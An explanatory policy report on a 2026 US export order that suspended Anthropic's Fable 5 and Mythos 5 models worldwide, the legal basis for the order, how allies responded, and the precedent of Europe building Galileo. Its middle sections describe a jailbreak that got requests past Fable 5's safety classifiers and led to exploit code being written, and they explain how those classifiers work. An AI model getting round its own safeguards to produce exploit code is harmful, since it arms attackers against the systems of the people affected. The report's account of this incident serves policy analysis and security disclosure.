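# Sudden loss of access to American AI, and whether it leads allies to build their own frontier models

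## How can a country be cut off from an AI model?

A handful of American companies own most of the world's leading AI models, and most users outside the United States access them over the internet, with the models running on machines the users don't own or control. A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. An *access cutoff* occurs when a government or supplier suddenly stops a foreign user from using such a model, or the chips or computing behind it. For America's allies this was mostly a theoretical worry until June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. Two weeks later the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it dropped the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing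 them.

The *middle powers* face the hardest choice. These are states with significant economic or technical weight other than the United States and China, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain, and the larger members of the European Union. They can keep buying American models and accept the risk of losing access, spend heavily on building their own, or look for something in between. Which option makes sense depends a good deal on what can be cut off and who can do it.

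### What a foreign user depends on

Training a model fixes the values of billions of numbers, called its *weights*. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The leading American developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access to a hosted service. The customer's software sends a request through an interface called an API, the model runs in a distant data centre, and the answer comes back. The data centres rely on specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Chips and data-centre capacity are together called *compute*.

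| Layer | Who can stop supply | How fast | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The developer, a cloud company that resells the model, or the US government by an order to either | Hours | Nothing on the withdrawn model; other models, if the order leaves them alone |
| Model weights | The developer, by not publishing the next version; a government, by restricting export | At once for new versions, never for copies already downloaded | Every downloaded copy, at the capability it had on that day |
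| Data centres | The company that operates them, or that company's home government | As fast as the operator can close an account | Sites under local ownership and operation |
| Chips | The designer, the factories and toolmakers behind it, or a government that licenses exports | At once for new deliveries; users feel it over months or years | Chips already installed, until they fail or fall behind |

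Access to a hosted model is especially easy to cut off because the customer has no copy of the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and the company shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that night. A ministry that never signed a contract with Anthropic could also lose a function because one of its suppliers relied on the models. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to search for calls to the two models in internal tools, autonomous agents and code-management software, and to check whether outside vendors were still routing requests to them. Anthropic's older models stayed up throughout. In a cutoff like this, a user loses the difference in capability between the withdrawn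 model and the best one still available, which may be large for someone hunting software vulnerabilities but trivial for someone summarising minutes.

A local data centre does not guarantee access to an American model, though politicians like to present it as the solution. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* points out that in New Zealand, where investors are putting billions into new sites, a data centre in Southland keeps data onshore but doesn't change who controls the model that runs there. US-based companies also control the great majority of cloud computing, according to Prospect, so an American company may still operate a data centre on allied soil.

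Chips differ in that they keep working after delivery without anyone's continued permission. Japan's Noetra project, a publicly backed effort to build models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts that cluster as still exposed to American jurisdiction. An embargo would leave the installed machines running, but would hurt Noetra when it wanted to expand the cluster or replace the chips with the next generation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the American chip rule of November 2026 can also restrict what an owner does with chips after delivery. That restriction is legal rather than physical, so a government willing to defy it could keep using its chips, though it would face penalties and probably lose its next order.

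The chip supply chain has many *chokepoints*, steps controlled by so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can stop everyone downstream. The United States doesn't control all of them. Brookings lists lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the things the American industry needs and buys from Europe, Japan and South Korea. In the same analysis, Brookings warns against using these positions as weapons, arguing that this would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

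Weights are the only layer where a user can fully protect itself from being cut off. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so nobody can switch off the copies already made. For an American ally, the difficulty is that some of the best ones are Chinese. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* reports that Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led one well-known ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. A downloaded model also falls behind as frontier models improve, and its user still has to find the compute to run it.

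### What people mean by sovereign AI

In this report, *sovereign AI* means AI that a state can keep running and control without another state's permission. People who use the phrase disagree about how much of the AI must be domestic. An article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, treats the data, compute, talent and energy behind AI as one stack. It calls sovereignty strong when every part is domestic and weak when trusted allies hold some control. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* requires only that a country be sure nobody else can control what it does with its AI, much as governments rely on the Linux operating system, which no nation owns or can withdraw.

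Sellers use the word "sovereign" even more loosely. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed products marketed as sovereign and found that few smaller vendors use the word to mean fully domestic. Most build on foreign foundations. This may be a sensible way to spread risk, but a buyer should ask which layer the product secures. Weak sovereignty in particular depends on a trusted ally not using its share of the control, and in the June order the ally used it.

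### How American law reaches an ally's users

An *export control* is a legal rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the main civilian statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the detailed rules under it, called the Export Administration Regulations.

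The regulations apply to exports, which BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines to include both sending an item out of the United States and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a *deemed export*, because the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco receives controlled source code from a colleague, that counts as an export to Canada. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The definition makes no exception for citizens of allied states.

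Export controls ordinarily affect allies little, since many depend on the destination and friendly countries get easier terms. An "is informed" letter can remove that advantage. Under section 744.22 of the regulations, BIS may tell one company, "individually by specific notice", that it now needs a licence for particular exports. BIS can do this when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up serving military intelligence in a listed group of countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. No ally is on the list, but the licence requirement can extend beyond the listed countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter required a licence for export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The reasoning is apparently that an item sent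 to a friend can leak to an enemy. A user in Tokyo or Ottawa therefore falls under the order as a possible route for diversion, even if no one suspects Japan or Canada of anything.

A licence requirement sounds milder than a ban. Under this section, though, officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the letter also takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a regulation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This should concern allies, because the State Department manages America's alliances but may have no formal say before an order affects them.

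BIS had used these letters for years to restrict chip sales to China, so the June 2026 controls were new only in their breadth and in what they restricted. In October 2023, BIS told Nvidia that controls due to start after 30 days applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls Effective Immediately* (2023). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government does not publish these letters and that they often come before broader public restrictions.

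### Is using a model an export at all?

Many lawyers doubt that existing export controls cover remote use of an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export so long as no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives evidently thought BIS lacked this power, since it passed a bill in January 2026 that would give BIS control over remote access.

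*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues from the text of the regulations that access is hard to call a release of the underlying technology, because someone who sends Fable a question sees only an answer, never its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could reply that access is as good as release because of *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to object code, the version of an ordinary program that customers receive and computers execute. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, but the regulations still exclude it from deemed exports, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not counted as release before.

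Rozenshtein offers the government a better but narrower argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer might qualify if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But this would justify blocking only dangerous answers, and to block all of them Commerce would have to show that the developer's filters do not work, which the two sides dispute. A control on the weights alone would fit the law best. It would affect the developer's own foreign staff but barely affect foreign customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

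Commerce also cited a power in the 2018 Act to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that the Act requires when it uses that power (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

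The sceptics seem to have the stronger legal argument, but it is less clear how much that should reassure an ally. A developer facing criminal penalties obeys the same evening, while a court takes weeks at best, and Congress could grant the missing authority at any time. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not bring new models to the government voluntarily. A company that takes this seriously may do what the government wants without being sent a letter.

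### Orders, company decisions and slow denial

A company can deny foreigners access to a model without a government order. Developers choose which countries they sell in and who gets a new model first. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its ability to find security flaws made wider distribution too risky. A foreign bank outside the group lost no access it already had, but it lacked a tool that some of its competitors, and perhaps some of its attackers, might soon be using.

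Government and company decisions can be hard to tell apart. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown says that a developer it does not name limited a release that same day at the government's request and expected broader availability within weeks. Unlike a licence letter, such a request gives an excluded ally no legal instrument to challenge.

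Access can also be denied slowly, without ever ending, by becoming later, more expensive or more conditional. According to Brookings, Washington might respond to a joint middle-power AI effort it disliked by attaching licence conditions to advanced chips, tightening end-use terms in cloud contracts, applying pressure through security relationships or imposing tariffs on semiconductors. Brookings also discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Under the draft, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, so it is evidence that the idea was considered inside the department, but not yet that it is policy. Slow denial is hard to plan for because there is no single day on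 which a government would know to turn to its fallback.

### Aimed at an ally, or only hitting one

The June order covered foreigners of every nationality, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans lost the models too, because the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. These facts mostly support Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, who in *The Anthropic episode* rejects the popular European reading of the order as proof of an American "kill switch" over the continent. He argues that the order may have been a legitimate response to a security concern or a clumsy one, but that it was not a deliberate act against Europe or any other ally. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) nevertheless described allies' cyber capabilities as stunted by the loss.

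Users can't tell at first whether a cutoff was aimed at their country or was a side effect of some other order, but the remedies differ. A government that cuts off an ally on purpose wants something, and the ally can bargain or threaten to withhold something in return, such as lithography machines or memory chips. Those threats do little against an unintended cutoff. An exemption agreed in advance would help more, as would a reliable way for developers to check who their users are, so that an order against a few need not shut out everyone. A deliberate cutoff could also block chips and cloud accounts at the same time as the hosted model, and last as long as the dispute behind it. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, argues that Washington cannot promise allies it will never cut them off, but can set clear rules for when it would.

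## What happened in the June 2026 cutoff?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which refuses most cybersecurity work, went to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations find and fix security flaws in their own software. Partners had received an earlier preview in April, and some press accounts mistakenly date Mythos 5 to that month.

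Glasswing had already caused friction with Washington. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The paper cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some accounts identified as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so some officials wanted a control before anyone had found the flaw that triggered it.

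### From release to shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells its models. Its researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after release and found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

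The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning and evidence the company had that Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Both sides agree that Anthropic opposed withdrawal, arguing that the jailbreak was minor.

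The written directive came at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer either model. Under the deemed-export rule, giving access to a foreigner inside the United States also counted as an export. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an account opened in Boston with an American credit card may belong to a French citizen. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

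### What the Amazon researchers found

On 12 June Anthropic said a demonstration of the jailbreak had turned up a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". By 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The company then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deny China any capability described in the Amazon report, since a Chinese model already had them all.

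Anthropic attributes the result to how it sets its safeguards. *Classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation, block requests that look dangerous and requests that could serve either attack or defence. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. In its view, the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

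Most of this evidence comes from the company under investigation or from people it chose to consult. The best support would be the judgement of the Commerce Department's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but that also comes through Anthropic. The company wrote in its post that the testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

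The comparison with weaker models shows only that this particular jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Underneath its safeguards, Fable 5 has the capabilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had warned that without them the model "could be misused to cause serious damage" (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). An official who heard, two days after release, that someone had got past the safeguards had reason to wonder whether a later jailbreak would give an attacker more.

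### The government's reasons

Officials presented the control as temporary. One told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. Senior officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company and said a pause or a fix would have avoided the affair.

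The White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Albergotti could not establish which group had allegedly gained access or how the White House knew. This was potentially the government's most serious reason, but it has the least public evidence behind it.

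Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic, which had refused to agree to terms with the Pentagon that would have allowed domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic as a national security threat the week the order went out. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, so the concern evidently went beyond Anthropic. This is less reassuring for allies than a grudge, which would have left other American suppliers safe.

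### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no known technique provides them. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

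| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | The selected American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners at home and abroad |

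The letter of 26 June allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Before the order, about 200 firms had access to some version of Mythos through Glasswing. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

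Washington settled for less than an unbreakable guardrail. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more innocent requests during routine coding. It also made four commitments:

- to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release;
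- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and compute for joint research;
- to work towards a shared voluntary standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Officials might have disagreed, but a common scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June.

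Anthropic describes its promises as collaboration, but Lutnick made them a condition of lifting the restrictions. In a letter seen by Reuters, he cited the company's agreement to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Access for a customer in Paris or Seoul now depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps its promises to the American government, under an arrangement that does not include allied governments.

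### What allied governments asked for

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded fairly mildly within two days. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", he said in Ireland on 14 June (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*), but he thought it would be a mistake to accept the situation without diversifying. On the same day, the European Commission objected that the controls treated Americans differently from everyone else, and said they "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

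British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies. He had a decent argument, since the British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. An administration official told the New York Post, in *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), that an exemption for any country, even a member of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, would be "completely illogical". Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, took the episode as evidence that the country needed more "sovereign AI capability".

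The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries raised the idea of giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models with American officials, chiefly Lutnick. A diplomatic source told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Reuters did not name the governments that raised the idea, so it is unclear whether Japan, whose leader attended the summit, was among them. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

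President Emmanuel Macron of France took up the idea on the last day, when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined the leaders. The G7 Research Group notes that heads of AI companies had never before attended such a working session. Macron planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that he accepted that frontier models were dangerous and called the order a "wake-up call" about the danger, but described the American reaction as "in some regards strictly nationalist". In Reuters footage, he says the answer "cannot be non-cooperation between democracies" and promises a platform on which some of them would work together on AI risks.

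The report that G7 allies would be refused exemptions was correct, and no ally got one in June, but this did not amount to a lasting ban. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any rollback would probably apply globally. This happened with Fable 5, which returned to British and American users on the same day, but Mythos 5 went to Americans first.

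### Power over allies, or a side effect?

Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that Washington was "inaugurating an era" in which it turned American AI into a weapon against traditional allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues instead that the administration wanted the model shut down for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He thinks officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies, and concludes that the rest of the world is so powerless that it can lose frontier AI as "mere collateral damage" of domestic American policy.

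The sequence of events on 12 June supports Leicht's view. The government first demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. A government seeking leverage over Europe would have had no reason to start with that demand. City AM mentions a report that the government originally intended to force a complete withdrawal, rather than to target Britain or Europe. The cutoff order also conflicted with the administration's own strategy, which aims to "drive adoption of American AI systems" around the world, as Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) points out.

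Still, Leicht overstates how little officials thought about other countries. The dispute over the Korean telecommunications firm shows that they already saw companies in allied states as a possible route to China. Whatever they intended on 12 June, they had heard from Ottawa, London and Brussels within four days. They kept the controls for another two weeks and then restored access for Americans first, knowing how this would affect allies. There is much less evidence that they wanted something from those allies in return. Lutnick's letter set conditions only on Anthropic's conduct, not on that of any foreign government.

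That could change now that officials have seen how much allies want access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published two days after the controls ended, describes an administration that treats models, chips and infrastructure as tools of influence and judges partners by how they help America win the AI race. Leicht also told Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), that no other country was close enough to the US in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider.

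### What users abroad lost

There is little evidence of actual harm. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but the model had been public for only three days, which is hardly enough time to build an essential service around it. Every older Anthropic model remained available, as did other companies' models, including GPT-5.5. A foreign security team using Fable 5 lost less than it might seem, because Fable 5 already passed blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which remained available. Programmers and researchers probably lost more, because they could no longer use the stronger model for work that its safeguards allowed.

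Users of Mythos had more at stake. Before the order, selected organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as healthcare, power and water, were using it to scan their own systems for vulnerabilities. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and neither of Anthropic's posts makes clear whether these organisations could keep using the April preview. If they could not, they lost weeks they could have spent looking for flaws that an attacker might find first.

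Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. Dozens of security experts, including staff of Nvidia, Zoom and Mercedes-Benz, signed an open letter warning that the withdrawal could make Western networks less secure. Neither Carns nor the ministers quoted above pointed to a breach or failed service that investigators had traced to the cutoff, which would be much stronger evidence than these complaints and warnings.

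European officials waited longest for Mythos 5. The Commission was still seeking access at the start of July, though by then it had GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos 5. That was about eleven weeks after the first American organisations got it back. The June order accounts for only part of the delay, because the EU had been asking for Mythos before the order and Anthropic had been rationing it from the start. But after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over which international partners could have it.

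An administration official also told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. American pressure later extended beyond hosted models, with the draft letter on Pax Silica in August and the chip rule in November.

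## What did allies do about depending on GPS?

Allied governments had faced a similar choice a generation earlier, over satellite navigation. The US built the Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of at least 24 satellites, for its armed forces. Since 1983, US policy has been to offer the civil signal free worldwide. By the late 1990s, transport, manufacturing and finance in Europe were coming to depend on it. The European Union responded by building its own global system, Galileo, and India built a smaller regional one. Britain lost part of its access to Galileo when it left the EU. It planned its own system but later dropped the plan.

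### How the United States could limit GPS

A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. With four satellites, it can calculate its latitude, longitude and height, and correct the error in its own cheap clock. The receiver sends nothing back, so the operator doesn't know who is using the signal and can't shut out one user or one nationality. To deny the civil signal to an enemy, the United States has to degrade or block it for everyone, or at least everyone in one area.

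For most of the 1990s, the US government made the public GPS signal slightly less accurate. Its page *Selective Availability* defines the feature of that name as an intentional degradation of the signal for national security reasons. Civilian users could expect a position within about 100 metres of the truth, which was accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for telling a driver which street to turn into. The American military had a separate encrypted signal, which it shared with NATO allies.

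Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that the United States would stop blurring civilian GPS signals at midnight on 1 May. Officials predicted that civil accuracy would improve to within 20 metres, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* gives a horizontal error of only 2.8 metres for one receiver in the first few hours after the change.

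The United States could stop blurring GPS signals because it had found a more targeted way to deny them. *GPS SA Factsheet*, a government document from the time, explains that the military had demonstrated technology for degrading GPS in one region without affecting the rest of the world. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the blurring feature, so a later president could not simply switch it back on. It kept other options for restricting GPS, though. *US to Shut Down GPS in Crisis* (2004) describes a December 2004 presidential policy that reportedly led to plans for shutting off civil GPS in certain emergencies.

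### Why Europe wanted its own satellites

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, first proposed a European role in satellite navigation in 1994. Its first project, EGNOS, corrects GPS signals over Europe and warns users when they are unreliable, but can't replace them. In February 1999 the Commission proposed a full satellite constellation. Its paper *Galileo* (1999) argued against leaving safety-critical navigation outside European control. The Commission also feared that a near-monopoly supplier could change the service or start charging for it, and it wanted European firms to share in a market it expected to reach €40 billion by 2005. It thought Europe had to decide quickly, before a new generation of American satellites made GPS the permanent standard.

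The European Commission had already tried to get a share of GPS. It wanted firm guarantees against disruption, a full role in designing, running and controlling a joint system, and access for European industry to every part of the market. In three rounds of talks in 1998, American officials ruled out joint ownership or control, mainly for military reasons.

The United States made Europe a counter-offer. If Europe adopted GPS as the global standard, Washington would consider giving it some part in civil operations and modernisation. It would also consider declaring an intention to keep the signal free, end Selective Availability, and give an agreed period of notice before any planned withdrawal. The offer was fairly weak, since Washington was promising only to consider stating an intention. Japan had already joined the United States in recognising GPS as a global standard, but the European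 Commission called continued reliance on foreign constellations the "zero option" and rejected it.

Clinton then ended Selective Availability without getting Europe's commitment in return, but Europe continued with Galileo. In November 2000, six months later, the Commission still called a European constellation "a prerequisite for the EU's independence" in satellite navigation, according to CORDIS's *Galileo project set to continue*. In a March 2002 statement, summarised in Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure* (2002), the Commission still complained about the accuracy of GPS. It also warned of risks that a more accurate signal did not remove: civilians could lose access to a military system in a crisis, and nobody guaranteed the service or took responsibility if it failed.

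It is harder to tell whether the fear of losing GPS would have been enough to sustain Galileo by itself. The European Court of Auditors' *The management of the Galileo programme's development and validation phase* (2009) lists political, economic and technological motives. The Commission pressed the economic one hard, claiming in 2002 that abandoning Galileo would put at risk 100,000 new jobs and a market of about €10 billion a year. Nardon's *Galileo and GPS* (2002) likewise describes a familiar kind of European industrial programme, meant partly to get European firms into a new market.

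The Register (2007) questioned whether Galileo would earn much from military customers, since NATO allies could already use the encrypted American signal. That access also weakens the security case for Galileo but doesn't eliminate it, because the United States controlled the encrypted signal too. A Commission note of January 2002 predicted that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence within 20 to 30 years. According to the note, one American company refused to sell the cryptographic processors for secure receivers except as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. The Pentagon, when asked about the case, replied that it could not intervene in industrial policy.

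### What the Americans objected to

The US State Department's *Media Note Explains U.S. Position on GPS-Galileo* (2002) said there was "no compelling need" for Europe's Galileo system because GPS would meet users' needs for the foreseeable future. The Washington think tank CSIS (2004) found this unconvincing because the Air Force had little incentive to improve GPS for civilians, and modernisation had been too slow and uncertain to make a European system look redundant.

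The military objection was more serious. The United States planned to move its forces to a new encrypted signal, the M-code, on frequencies separate from the civil signals. In a war, it could then jam the civil signals around a battlefield without disrupting its own troops' navigation. Galileo was to include the Public Regulated Service, an encrypted service for police, emergency services and security forces, and Europe proposed to put it on frequencies that overlapped with the M-code. If an enemy got hold of European receivers, the United States couldn't jam them without also jamming the M-code.

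Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, put this to European defence ministers in a letter dated 1 December 2001. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reported that he asked them to pass on his concerns before EU transport ministers met to discuss Galileo on 7 December. A British minister later confirmed to Parliament that London had also received a letter from Wolfowitz (Hansard, 2002). The transport ministers failed to agree, and EU leaders put off the decision until March. Loyola de Palacio, the commissioner in charge, said American pressure had increased since the 11 September attacks.

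In its reply, published in Times Higher Education as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission accepted that jamming one of two overlapping signals would disrupt the other. But it argued that international rules allowed shared frequencies, that encryption would prevent hostile users from accessing the European service, and that its negotiators had already offered flexible solutions. It also suspected that the letter was mainly meant to protect an American monopoly on secure navigation.

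The Commission was probably too dismissive, because the technical problem was real and the eventual agreement had to address it. But the letter's timing made it easy for Galileo's supporters to present American opposition as a reason to build it. French President Jacques Chirac warned that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned Galileo and other space projects, according to The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite*.

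In March 2002 the transport ministers agreed to go ahead. ENR's *New System Likely Following Vote* (2002) reported that they approved nearly $450 million to develop a 30-satellite system, due to be working by 2008.

### What the 2004 agreement settled

Once Europe had committed money, the Americans worked to make GPS and Galileo compatible. By December 2003 the two sides had informally agreed on the signal for Galileo's secure service, according to Satellite Today's *GPS, Galileo Harmonization Talks Advance* (2003). A month later, the US State Department's *U.S., EU Working on Global Positioning Systems Agreement* (2004) described a "historic opportunity" to create "independent, cooperative systems". Secretary of State Colin Powell signed the agreement with de Palacio and Ireland's foreign minister in June 2004.

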